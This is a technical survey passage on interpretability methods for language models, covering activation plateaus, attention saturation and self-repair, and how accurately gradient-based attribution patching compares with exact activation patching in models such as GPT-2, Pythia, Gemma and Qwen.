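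Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. For activations from real text, the divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. A rotation of 40° moves a vector by 68% of its own length, so these random perturbations had to be large to leave the plateau.

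Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, moved activations of the same model in a straight line, in 100 steps of 0.5. A typical activation had a length of about 56. They measured how far this shifted the activations after the final layer. On average, the shift rose most steeply at a perturbation length of 20.6 for moves towards activations from other prompts, and at 26.2 for moves towards random ones. When they instead divided the path to another prompt's activation into 100 equal parts, the steepest rise came 52% of the way along.

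They also found that the response before the sharp rise was approximately linear rather than flat, with a slope that varied from case to case. A gradient at the original activation would therefore underestimate the effect of a large step, but would not necessarily be zero. They found that the KL divergence could itself create the appearance of a plateau, even when they perturbed the final layer just before the model computes its logits. The divergence initially grows with the square of the step, so it looks flat near the origin even if the logits respond steadily. The 40° threshold in the earlier experiment may partly reflect this, although Heimersheim and Mendel also saw plateaus with other measures.

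The pattern also appears outside GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts and moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to the other's, measuring the output at 50 evenly spaced points. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". For this pair, the output of Qwen2-0.5B hardly changed at first, jumped, and then hardly changed again. For a more similar pair, about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. In the three dissimilar pairs, the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions changed in a similar way to the output, so the jump was not just an effect of measuring distances between activations.

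Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper with model size and training, while the curves for untrained models were nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream as divided into stable regions, inside which the output changes little. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. However, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) reports plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

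These regions are not simply places where one neuron is off or one attention head is saturated. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of MLP gates in the last layer changed sign between two prompts, although the output typically crossed only one sharp boundary. In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter and the boundaries sharper from layer to layer. Holding MLP outputs constant along the path removed the plateaus completely, while holding attention outputs constant made little difference. However, they altered only the last token's activation, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stayed the same, and the experiment does not show how often attention to those tokens is saturated.

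These experiments support the premise that trained models have flat regions around ordinary activations, but they give less support to the idea that a small perturbation is enough to leave those regions. In GPT-2 small, the sharp change came after a step of roughly a third to two thirds of the activation's length, which is about half the distance to another prompt's activation and so about half the size of a full replacement. The experiments also mostly alter the position that makes the prediction, so they leave open how far an earlier token's embedding has to move.

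### Sweeping the step size

No single step size suits every model, layer and direction, so a researcher has to try a range and examine the whole curve. A practical procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a target score that does not itself saturate, such as a logit difference. Choose a unit for the step, such as the length of the activation or its distance from a reference activation.
2. Use 32-bit numbers if memory allows. Apply several minute perturbations and note how much the score fluctuates. Ignore any later change that is no larger than this.
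3. Start at about a thousandth of the unit and double the step until it reaches the whole unit, which takes 11 runs. Then add evenly spaced steps wherever the curve bends.
4. Repeat the sweep in the opposite direction and keep the two sets of results apart.
5. Plot the change in the score against the step, together with the straight line that the gradient predicts.

If the measured curve follows the gradient's line, the gradient was adequate over that range. If the curve stays near zero and then rises well before the full unit, the score was saturated, and the bend shows how large a perturbation has to be. If it rises only near the full unit, ordinary masking or patching would have found the influence too. Large, erratic values that appear only at the smallest steps suggest rounding error. If the curve stays near zero throughout, this direction has no effect on its own, but another direction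 or a change to several tokens together might.

Turning a curve into a single number requires a threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define the plateau-breaking angle as the smallest rotation at which the response exceeds a set level. They first used the same level for all directions, but by one measure the most responsive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive one, so some directions never reached the threshold while others passed it almost immediately. They then compared directions in pairs and set the level at half the maximum response of the less responsive direction. This locates the bend reliably, but it does not measure the size of the effect, since even a negligible response has a halfway point. A ranking of tokens therefore needs the height of the curve as well as the position of its bend.

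Averaging across prompts can also mislead, because if the score jumps sharply on every prompt but at different step sizes, the average curve rises gradually. Lee and Heimersheim warn that their own averages may hide such differences in shape. Individual curves show whether the score jumps on each prompt. Applying the same range of step sizes to every token prevents a researcher from enlarging the step for a favored token until it appears to matter. For a prompt of 100 tokens, the basic sweep in both directions takes about 2,200 forward passes, and it tests only one line through each token's embedding.

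## Which direction to move, and which tokens to move together

An embedding can move in endlessly many directions, and any subset of the tokens can move at once. Structured perturbations narrow this search.

### Kinds of structure

The most obvious direction is towards another real token. Replacing "store" with "park" adds the difference between their embeddings, which sets both the direction and the length of the step. Isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point anywhere, hardly ever resembles such a difference. The difficulty with real tokens is the number of candidates, since GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and a 100-token prompt therefore has about 5 million single-token replacements.

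A minimal pair limits the choice to a replacement that changes only one fact in the prompt, such as swapping "John" for "Mary". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares such swaps with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings. Over 500 prompts like the one about John and Mary, adding this noise to the second mention of the repeated name lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.481 to 0.129. This drop shows that the name matters, but the noise is far larger than the normal variation between embeddings, and the resulting vector matches no real token. A swap produces an ordinary prompt with its own right answer, so the researcher can measure how far the model's prediction has moved from one name to the other.

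For internal activations, researchers can find a direction by averaging over many minimal pairs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used at least 30 pairs per concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and averaged the differences. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one sentence, leaving a "contrastive" direction associated with the concept.

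A perturbation can also be structured by which elements it changes together, such as both mentions of a name, all the tokens of a sentence, or several attention scores inside the model. Adding independent noise to each element also changes them all at once, but in unrelated directions, so it seldom produces the combination of changes that would alter the output.

### Sensitive directions in GPT-2

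A direction is well chosen if a shorter step along it changes the output. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this in GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text. They moved the last token's activation near the start of the network, either towards an activation from an unrelated passage or towards a random vector drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output changed after a shorter step towards real activations than towards the random vectors. Isotropic noise had much less effect than either.

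They explain this by assuming that a model represents concepts as directions, called features, and that any one activation contains relatively few of them. If so, moving towards a real activation changes a few features a lot, while a random move changes many features slightly. They also tried blends of one real direction with two random ones, and the pure real direction needed the smallest step. However, they compared it with only two alternatives in a space of 768 dimensions.

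In the experiment by Giglemiani and colleagues, the steepest change came about a fifth sooner towards real activations than towards matched random ones, a moderate gain in step size. Results for individual prompts overlapped considerably, since the standard deviation in each group was nearly as large as the difference between the averages. The researchers also built artificial targets from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Targets made from features of suitable frequency closed about a quarter of the gap between random and real targets. Targets that also matched the angles between features in real activations closed about four fifths of the gap.

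All of these moves also subtract part of the original activation. To isolate that effect, Lee and Heimersheim compared five directions, including two new baselines without this subtraction. In the table, *x* is the original activation, *a* stands for real activations from other text, and *r* stands for random vectors with the mean and covariance of real activations.

| Direction | Construction | Subtracts the original activation |
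|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | Random vector with no preferred direction | No |
| Towards a random activation | *r* − *x* | Yes |
| Towards a real activation | *a* − *x* | Yes |
| Between two random activations | *r*₁ − *r*₂ | No |
| Between two real activations | *a*₁ − *a*₂ | No |

They applied steps of up to 101 units before layer 6, at every position in about 2 million tokens of text, and averaged the KL divergence from the original prediction. Subtracting *x* made the effects larger. Without the subtraction, real and random activations had almost the same effect, and both still had a clearly larger effect than isotropic noise.

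A random vector with the right covariance favors the directions in which activations usually vary, but it has no connection with any particular text. Most of the advantage over isotropic noise in this experiment therefore came from following that general pattern, and very little came from using real activations. Heimersheim later added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in its result on sensitive directions. Sparse autoencoder features all beat isotropic noise too, but whether they beat the covariance-matched baseline depended on how the autoencoder was trained.

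Subtracting the original activation may matter less near the start of the network. In a forum version of the paper, Daniel (2024) reports that it made little difference at layer 2 when the response was measured as the distance between final-layer activations. Giglemiani and colleagues used the same measure at layer 1. Subtraction alone can't explain the gap they found, because both of their directions include it.

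Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim added a stricter control for their contrastive directions. It averages 30 differences between activations, as a contrastive direction does, but pairs the prompts at random, so it shares everything except the concept. They then tested whether a model treats a concept's direction differently from a blend of two concepts. Their model of the response has an exponent *p*. For two equally sensitive directions, it implies that an even blend must move the activation sideways by

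2^(1/2 − 1/*p*)

times as far as either pure direction to leave the flat region. With *p* = 2 the factor is 1, so the blend works just as well. For the wealth and gender directions in Gemma-2-9B they measured *p* = 2.40, which makes the factor 1.06. Contrastive directions averaged about 2.3 across six models, while the controls stayed near 2.

These results support choosing directions from minimal pairs, since the models respond to them differently than to arbitrary mixtures. But the advantage is about 5% of the step length, so a step of half the distance between two prompts is still large. The experiments also add concepts to unrelated text, so they measure what the models could respond to, not which parts of a prompt produced a prediction.

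### Attention self-repair

Some influence stays hidden when only one token is perturbed, whatever the direction. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a case of this in the attention mechanism, called attention self-repair. It occurs when two or more positions have large attention weights and similar value vectors. Lowering the attention score of one position shifts its weight to the others, which supply nearly the same information, so the head's output hardly changes.

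The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let *a*ⱼ be the attention score of position *j*, *s*ⱼ its attention weight, and *g*ⱼ the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight. Raising *a*ⱼ raises *s*ⱼ at the rate *s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ) and lowers every other weight *s*ₖ at the rate *s*ⱼ*s*ₖ. By the chain rule,

∂*f*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ(1 − *s*ⱼ)*g*ⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ *s*ⱼ*s*ₖ*g*ₖ

The weights sum to one, so 1 − *s*ⱼ equals the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

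∂*f*/∂*a*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ *s*ₖ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ)

Each term compares position *j* with one alternative. The term is zero if the alternative has no weight, or if a unit of attention has the same effect there as at *j*.

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with weights of [0.5, 0.5, 0] and values of [1, 1, 0]. The output is the weighted average, 1. If the output is also the target score, then *g* is [1, 1, 0], and the derivative for the first attention score is

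0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0

Removing the first score changes the weights to [0, 1, 0], and the output is still 1. Removing only the second also leaves the output at 1. Removing both moves all the attention to the third position, and the output falls to 0. The capped sum shows the same pattern, but here neither weight is saturated by itself, because a weight is most sensitive to its own score at 0.5.

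Real softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a more realistic version of the example uses attention scores of 5, 5 and 0. The weights are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003, and the output is 0.997. Lowering one of the large scores by 5 reduces the output by 0.003. Lowering both by 5 makes all three weights equal and reduces the output by 0.33, about 50 times the sum of the two separate effects.

Both scores have to fall together, and by a large amount. Lowering both by 1 reduces the output by only 0.006, because two scores that fall together behave like a single position with a weight of 0.997. Random noise would rarely produce a large enough joint change. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 on each score lowers both by 5 or more about once in 26,000 draws.

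To generalize the argument, Edin and colleagues call a position significant if its weight exceeds a small threshold ε, and assume that *g* is the same at all significant positions. For a significant position *j*, the terms that compare it with other significant positions cancel. The remaining weights are at most ε, so

|∂*f*/∂*a*ⱼ| ≤ ε*s*ⱼ Σₖ |*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ|

where the sum covers the positions below the threshold. This limit is tight only if those positions have little attention in total. In a long prompt, hundreds of them can each have a tiny weight and still hold a sizable share together, in which case the gradient may remain substantial.

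Perturbing one attention score at a time therefore fails as the gradient does, however large the step. Masking one token at a time can fail in the same way. If a head attends to two mentions of a name, masking one may shift the head's attention to the other. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding can detect influence that masking misses, because it includes the path through the value vector. In the example, the output has a slope of 0.5 with respect to the first value, but masking that token so that it receives no attention leaves the output unchanged.

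### How often self-repair occurs

Edin and colleagues searched for self-repair in Gemma, Llama and Qwen language models. Each head has a separate set of attention weights at each position. For every input, they ranked all the weights by *g*ⱼ*s*ⱼ and kept the sets that had a weight in the top 1% and at least two weights above 0.01. If the standard deviation of *g* across those positions was less than a tenth of its mean, they counted the set as a case of self-repair.

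They found such cases in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Since the criterion uses only derivatives and weights, they checked it by removing the two largest attention scores in each case, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, on a dataset of claims to verify against a document, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. Other models and groups of three scores gave similar results. Loosening the limit on *g* from a tenth to a fifth added cases, but with weaker self-repair.

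These results establish that this kind of redundancy is a regular feature of trained models, but it is less clear how much of a prediction it conceals. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, so a prompt of 336 tokens, the average length in that dataset, has about 172,000 sets of weights. Even 1,200 cases would be under 1% of these, although the search was deliberately limited to the most important ones. A token whose influence is hidden in one head may also have a visible effect through another.

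### A gradient that imitates a joint change

Edin and colleagues propose a substitute for joint perturbation that needs no additional runs. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the model's backward pass. Before computing the derivative of each attention softmax, it divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and recalculates the weights, which makes them more even. Positions with different values then receive enough weight that the terms in the gradient do not all vanish.

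In the example with scores of 5, 5 and 0, the recalculated weights are 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039. Putting them into the gradient formula raises the derivative for each large score from 0.0017 to 0.019. If both scores fall by 5, the original derivatives predict a drop of 0.017 in the output and the adjusted ones predict 0.19, while the actual drop is 0.33. The adjusted estimate is much closer, but its accuracy depends on the temperature, which Edin and colleagues chose by trying different values on two datasets.

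GIM also holds the scale factor in each normalization step constant, because otherwise removing one component makes the normalization amplify the rest. And it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues give the example of a query 4*x* and a key 5*x* with *x* = 3. Setting *x* to 0 would reduce their product from 180 to 0, but gradient times input gives 360, because it counts the input twice, once through the query and once through the key.

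They tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well a method finds a circuit, a small set of connections between components that can perform a task. The tasks include completing sentences like the one about John and Mary, doing arithmetic and answering multiple-choice questions. They mainly compared the method with EAP-IG, which applies attribution patching to connections and uses integrated gradients instead of a single gradient.

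The benchmark's performance ratio compares a circuit's preference for the right answer with the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes. A ratio of 0 matches a model with every connection ablated, and 1 matches the full model. The benchmark also uses a distance, which measures how far the circuit's preference is from the full model's in either direction.

| Method | Average performance ratio (higher is better) | Average distance from the full model (lower is better) |
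|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM had a higher performance ratio than EAP-IG in all 11 combinations of task and model. A ratio above 1 means the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out connections that favor the wrong one. GIM is therefore better at distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones, but the two methods tied on distance, so there is no evidence that GIM's circuits reproduce the model more closely. Edin and colleagues consider the distance flawed because it ranks connections by the absolute size of their scores, which penalizes a method for correctly giving harmful connections large negative scores.

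The benchmark also includes direct patching of one connection at a time, though only for the two smallest models. On GPT-2 it scored 2.30, slightly above GIM's 2.24. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 1.21 and 0.85 on two tasks, compared with 2.02 and 2.47 for GIM. Measuring each connection's separate effect exactly therefore did not guarantee a good circuit, as one would expect if the connections interact. These results do not isolate the effect of the temperature, because GIM used all three changes. A later section covers experiments on input tokens that remove the changes one at a time.

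### The cost of joint perturbation

Testing groups of tokens directly soon becomes impractical. The table assumes one replacement per token, one step size and a computer that runs the model 100 times a second.

| Test | Runs for *n* tokens | Runs for 500 tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token alone | *n* | 500 | 5 seconds |
| Every pair | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 124,750 | 21 minutes |
| Every group of three | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 | 20,708,500 | 2.4 days |
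| Every subset | 2ⁿ | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | Impossible |

A 22-step sweep of every pair would take 2.7 million runs. Testing pairs can also miss influence, because if three positions have equal attention weights and identical values, removing any two still leaves the output unchanged.

Grouping reduces the number of runs if related tokens are close together. Dividing the prompt into 25 sentences of 20 tokens leaves 25 single changes and 300 pairs to test. If one pair of sentences has a large joint effect, testing every token in one with every token in the other takes another 400 runs. But testing whole sentences first can miss tokens whose effects cancel within a sentence, and replacing two whole sentences is not a small perturbation.

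Another option is to start with both redundant tokens masked, since restoring either one then brings back the full output. Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoring as a test of whether something is sufficient, and removing as a test of whether it is necessary. Testing 500 tokens both ways takes only about 1,000 runs. But neither test detects A's influence if the output needs token C and at least one of A and B. Removing A has no effect because B remains, and restoring A to a fully masked prompt has no effect because C is missing.

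Shapley values cover such combinations by restoring the tokens of a fully masked prompt one at a time and averaging each token's effect over all possible orders. If two tokens are redundant, the first one restored brings back the output and the second adds nothing, so each gets a value of 0.5. An exact calculation requires every subset of tokens, but sampling random orders gives an estimate. For a 500-token prompt, 100 orders take about 50,000 runs and give a standard error of 0.05 for each redundant token. A token's value does not identify the other token in the pair. The method also relies on heavily altered text, because on average half the prompt is masked.

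Other methods look for the interactions themselves. *ProxySPEX* (2025) notes that one earlier framework could not handle more than about 20 inputs, which already have about a million subsets, whereas the SPEX algorithm scales to around 1,000. SPEX adapts a sparse Fourier transform, which writes the output for every possible mask as a sum of terms, one for each subset of tokens (*SPEX*, 2025). The sign of each term depends on whether an odd or even number of tokens in its subset are masked. A 500-token prompt has 2⁵⁰⁰ terms, but only four are nonzero if the output depends only on whether at least one of two particular tokens is present. SPEX can recover a few large terms from a limited sample of masked prompts, and a simple formula converts these terms into Shapley values. The algorithm becomes less reliable if the influence is spread over many weak interactions.

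### When to measure the joint effect

A larger joint effect is not necessarily better, a doubt Edin and colleagues raise about their own method. They argue that the choice between joint and separate effects depends on the causal question. An analyst should estimate the joint effect if the change of interest would alter several interacting attention scores, and the separate effect if it would alter only one, even if that effect is zero. For example, if a name appears twice in a prompt, deleting one mention may really make no difference to the prediction, even though the model would fail if both were deleted.

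The distinction is hard to apply to a change early in the network, because the number of paths from there to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that every change affects all the interacting scores. Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive and expect it to fail for some inputs and models. In those cases, GIM would credit a token with an effect that occurs only when other tokens also change.

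## Evidence from patching the inside of models

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching measures exactly. Both methods evaluate the same replacement, so apart from rounding, their results can differ only because the model's response is nonlinear. Computing both for every component shows how many important components the gradient misses. This is the most direct test of whether trained language models have influential components that gradients miss on ordinary prompts because the response is locally flat. However, the comparison cannot detect redundancy such as attention self-repair, because the measured effect of a single replacement is then also near zero.

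### The Pythia experiments

Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, using openly available Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each MLP neuron at each token position as a component in one set of tests, and the query, key, value and output vectors of each attention head as components in another. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, each with 40 heads and 20,480 neurons, so a seven-token prompt has about 40,000 attention components and 5 million neurons. The target score was the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

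Exact patching on this scale takes a lot of compute, so many of the results come from single pairs of prompts. In one pair, the actual prompt named Barcelona and the reference input named Beijing, and the model had to give the city's country. In another, Michael and Jessica go to a bar and Michael gives Jessica a drink, while in the reference input Ashley gives the drink to Michael. A third pair was two unrelated fragments of text. Kramár and colleagues also tested 120 pairs built from six names, and 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

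The prompts used cities and countries that even the smallest model predicted well. A model's confidence in its prediction shrinks all of a prompt's gradients equally, so it cannot explain why some components rank too low.

### False negatives among queries and keys

For the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues ranked the attention components by measured effect and again by the gradient's estimate. Many components with large measured effects ranked far lower by the estimate, and these false negatives were most common among queries and keys.

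They then calculated how much each replacement query or key changed the attention weights. For many of the false negatives, the replacement had changed at least one weight by a large amount, as one would expect from a saturated softmax.

This pattern alone is suggestive but not conclusive, because a replacement that changes attention a lot is also more likely to have a large effect, and only components with large effects can become serious false negatives. A correction that targets the softmax is a better test.

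### Recomputing the softmax

The query-key correction calculates the change in attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the actual prompt and store the keys and attention weights. Run it on the reference input and store the queries.
2. Combine the reference query with the actual keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights that patching the query would produce.
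3. Subtract the original weights.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

If *s*ₖ is the original weight on position *k* and *s*′ₖ the new one, the estimate is

corrected effect = Σₖ (*s*′ₖ − *s*ₖ) · ∂*f*/∂*s*ₖ

In the earlier example of a head with two positions, a replacement lowers the dominant weight from 0.999 to 0.5. If the target score has a derivative of 2 with respect to this weight and 0 with respect to the other, ordinary attribution patching predicts that the score will fall by 0.014. The corrected estimate is a fall of 1.0, which is also the actual effect if the rest of the model responds linearly.

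A key takes more work, because the queries at its own position and every later one all use it. Recomputing every softmax separately for every key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues found a shortcut. When one attention score changes by Δ*a*, the weight on its position becomes

*s*′ = σ(log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) + Δ*a*)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The other weights keep their proportions to one another, so each is multiplied by (1 − *s*′)/(1 − *s*). This reduces the time to the square of the prompt's length, and correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

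The correction greatly reduced the number of false negatives. Since it changes only the treatment of the softmax, the result links those misses to attention saturation and supports the premise that attention in trained models is saturated on ordinary prompts. The result is weaker evidence about whether a modest change is enough to reveal the influence, because the correction moves each query or key all the way to its value on the reference input. The correction also recovers most of what the gradient missed without a perturbed run of the whole model, since it makes a finite change only at the softmax and then uses ordinary gradients.

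### Cancellation and GradDrop

The gradient also missed some neurons, and the query-key correction does not change the estimates for neurons. Kramár and colleagues attribute these misses to cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effects through later layers. Their remedy, GradDrop, takes each layer in turn, sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, and re-estimates every component's effect without the paths through that layer. For each component, it then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one.

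In the earlier example, the direct effect is 1, the indirect effect is −0.9, and the gradient estimates a total of 0.001 instead of 0.1. If these are the effects of a neuron in a 36-layer model, and the indirect effect runs through a single later layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1. Dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 34 layers gives 0.001. These estimates sum to 1.034, and dividing by 35 gives about 0.03. This is still too low but about 30 times the original estimate, so an analyst who patches the highest-ranked neurons first would reach this one much sooner.

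To check that cancellation was responsible, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Of the three most serious false negatives that GradDrop corrected on the Barcelona prompt, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. A ratio of 12.2 means the total effect was only 8% of the size of the direct effect, so the indirect effects must have either nearly cancelled the direct effect or slightly outweighed it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its ratio cannot confirm cancellation, although two of its indirect paths could have cancelled each other.

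GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. It helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because effects that nearly cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. For many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and the query-key correction alone for attention components. For single pairs, they recommend AtP*, which combines the correction with GradDrop.

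### Gradients compared with cheaper forms of patching

An analyst usually wants to find the few components with the largest effects without patching all of them. Kramár and colleagues measured the cost of this in forward passes, counting both the initial estimates and the exact patches needed to confirm the components in order of their estimates. They compared attribution patching with several methods that use no gradients:

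- patching components one at a time in random order;
- patching random sets containing 1% or 3% of the components, and comparing the average effect of the sets that include a component with that of the sets that do not;
- patching fixed blocks of components, then testing the members of the blocks with the largest effects;
- patching blocks within larger blocks, to narrow the search in stages.

Plain attribution patching clearly outperformed all of these, and AtP* improved on it further. Both were only somewhat less effective on the pair of unrelated fragments. Three of the competing methods perturb several components jointly, so making a finite change to a group of components is not automatically a better way to find influence than using the gradient. But the groups were random, and the methods assume that effects within a group are roughly additive. A group chosen because its members interact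 might reveal more.

AtP* still missed some components, and finding all of the most important components sometimes took many more patches than finding 90% of them. Kramár and colleagues conclude that the remaining false negatives are a small minority. To check for them, they propose setting aside the 1,024 components with the highest estimates, patching random sets of the others, and using a statistical test to calculate an upper limit on the largest effect still hidden. In one of their examples, the limit came close to the largest actual false negative reasonably early.

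These results concern the ranking of the estimates, not their accuracy, and cover only a few kinds of prompt. AtP* also performed notably worse on the name task when Kramár and colleagues reversed the direction of patching, inserting activations from the actual prompt into the reference run. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### How common saturation is

Practitioners disagree about how often these failures matter. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components and uses gradients to decide which ones each input needs. In an online discussion of the method, one participant doubted that gradients were accurate enough. Danielle Ensign, an interpretability researcher, replied that gradient scores, especially from integrated gradients, are "almost identical" to the scores from removing each component. The method's developers had also noticed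 little difference when they removed components individually, but they had done this mostly in a small hand-coded network and expected plain gradients to fall short in larger models.

The sceptical participant said the main case where gradients predictably fail is a saturated softmax. If a head has learned to attend to one position very reliably, that reliability makes its slope small, so the gradient may miss some of the most important things a network does. Ensign asked whether this happens in modern language models, and the other participant did not know.

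Ensign's evidence was a side-by-side comparison in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which studied the name-completion task in Mamba, a recurrent language model. Mamba has no attention softmax, so the comparison cannot measure how often saturated attention causes errors. Ensign reported seeing similar agreement in transformers but gave no figures in the discussion.

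Later measurements support Ensign on neurons. Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, using 30 prompts for each of three tasks: name completion, factual completion and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The absolute errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.5% of the sum of the absolute measured effects for names, 1.8% for facts and 1.4% for agreement. If the gradient gave a neuron a score of zero, that neuron's entire effect would count as error, so the neurons it missed completely could account for no more than about 2% of the total effect on average.

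For attention heads, the errors seem concentrated in a few places. In a test on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, patching only the heads with the highest estimates was enough to identify 99.2% of the ten largest effects in one setting of the name task.

Neither result covers queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found most of the serious misses. Neurons are also a favorable case for gradient attribution, because researchers usually score a neuron's output. The output comes after the activation function, so the flat parts of that function do not affect the gradient. Kramár and colleagues chose to score the output for this reason. A query or key feeds almost directly into a softmax, whose flat parts can affect the gradient.

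Nanda similarly found attribution patching reasonably accurate for small pieces such as head outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream. One reason is normalization. At the last position, just before the final normalization, the prediction depends on the residual stream's direction but not its length, so the gradient along that direction is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates that replacing the entire residual stream there with zero would have no effect, even though the prediction depends entirely on it.

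The strongest contrary result comes from very small models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which covers models from a two-layer transformer up to Pythia-70M, reports that after training had converged, attribution patching was negatively correlated with the measured effects, which makes its ranking worse than a random one. However, attribution patching was the best low-compute method in the experiments by Kramár and colleagues, where even the smallest model was about six times as large as Pythia-70M, so the failure does not seem to extend to larger models in the same family.

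There is still no good estimate of how often a single dominant position saturates attention in recent models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) cites Edin and colleagues for the claim that easily saturated softmax gradients are a major reason gradient attribution fails in language models. But Edin and colleagues counted cases of attention self-repair, in which several positions share the attention, so their counts do not settle Ensign's question about single dominant positions.

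### Correcting estimates with a few exact patches

If gradients are mostly accurate, a small number of exact patches might be enough to correct them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 256 patches per layer, enough to cover under 2% of the neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B and 1% in Qwen3-32B. They sorted the neurons by the size of their estimates, divided them into eight equal groups and patched eight neurons from each. For each of these 64 neurons, they calculated the error as the measured effect minus the estimate. They then added the median error to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron, and used the other 192 patches to replace the highest remaining estimates with exact values.

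The shift helps when most errors have the same sign. For example, errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 add up to 0.09, but adding the median, 0.03, to each estimate reduces the total error to 0.02. In roughly half of the cases on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign. Curvature is one source of error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), by two of the same researchers, divides the error into a quadratic term that can be estimated from the curvature and a smaller remainder.

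An analyst could instead have used the 64 sample patches to check more of the highest estimates. Zhang and colleagues show that the reduction in total error equals the benefit of the best possible shift, minus the loss from estimating that shift with a sample, minus the error that those extra checks would have removed. On Gemma-2-9B, the sample median achieved 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit. The table gives the remaining error as a share of the total measured effect, for the same 30 prompts per task.

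| Method | Names | Facts | Agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 1.83% | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| With exact patches of the highest estimates | 1.29% | 1.73% | 0.91% | 1.3–2.6 |
| AtP* with exact patches | 1.29% | 1.72% | 0.90% | 2.6–3.5 |
| With exact patches and the median shift | 0.95% | 1.23% | 0.72% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

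AtP* adds almost nothing here, as expected, since its query-key correction does not apply to neurons. In their main experiments, which used up to 100 prompts per task, Zhang and colleagues compared the median shift with spending the same computing time on more checks of the highest estimates. The shift lowered the average error by 17–26% on Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% on Qwen3-14B and 14–18% on Qwen3-32B. The errors are small enough for rounding to matter. When they recalculated the reference effects with a 64-bit final step, the gain on Gemma-2-9B fell to 10–23%.

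The sample has to include neurons with low estimates. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median error from the neurons with the highest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task. It nearly doubled the error for the names task on Gemma-2-9B.

The method lowers the average error but does little to find individual false negatives. Every unmeasured neuron receives the same shift, so a neuron with a large effect and an estimate near zero still looks like one whose effect really is near zero. The method reveals the neuron's true effect only if the neuron is in the sample, and the chance of that is about 1 in 220 on Gemma-2-9B.

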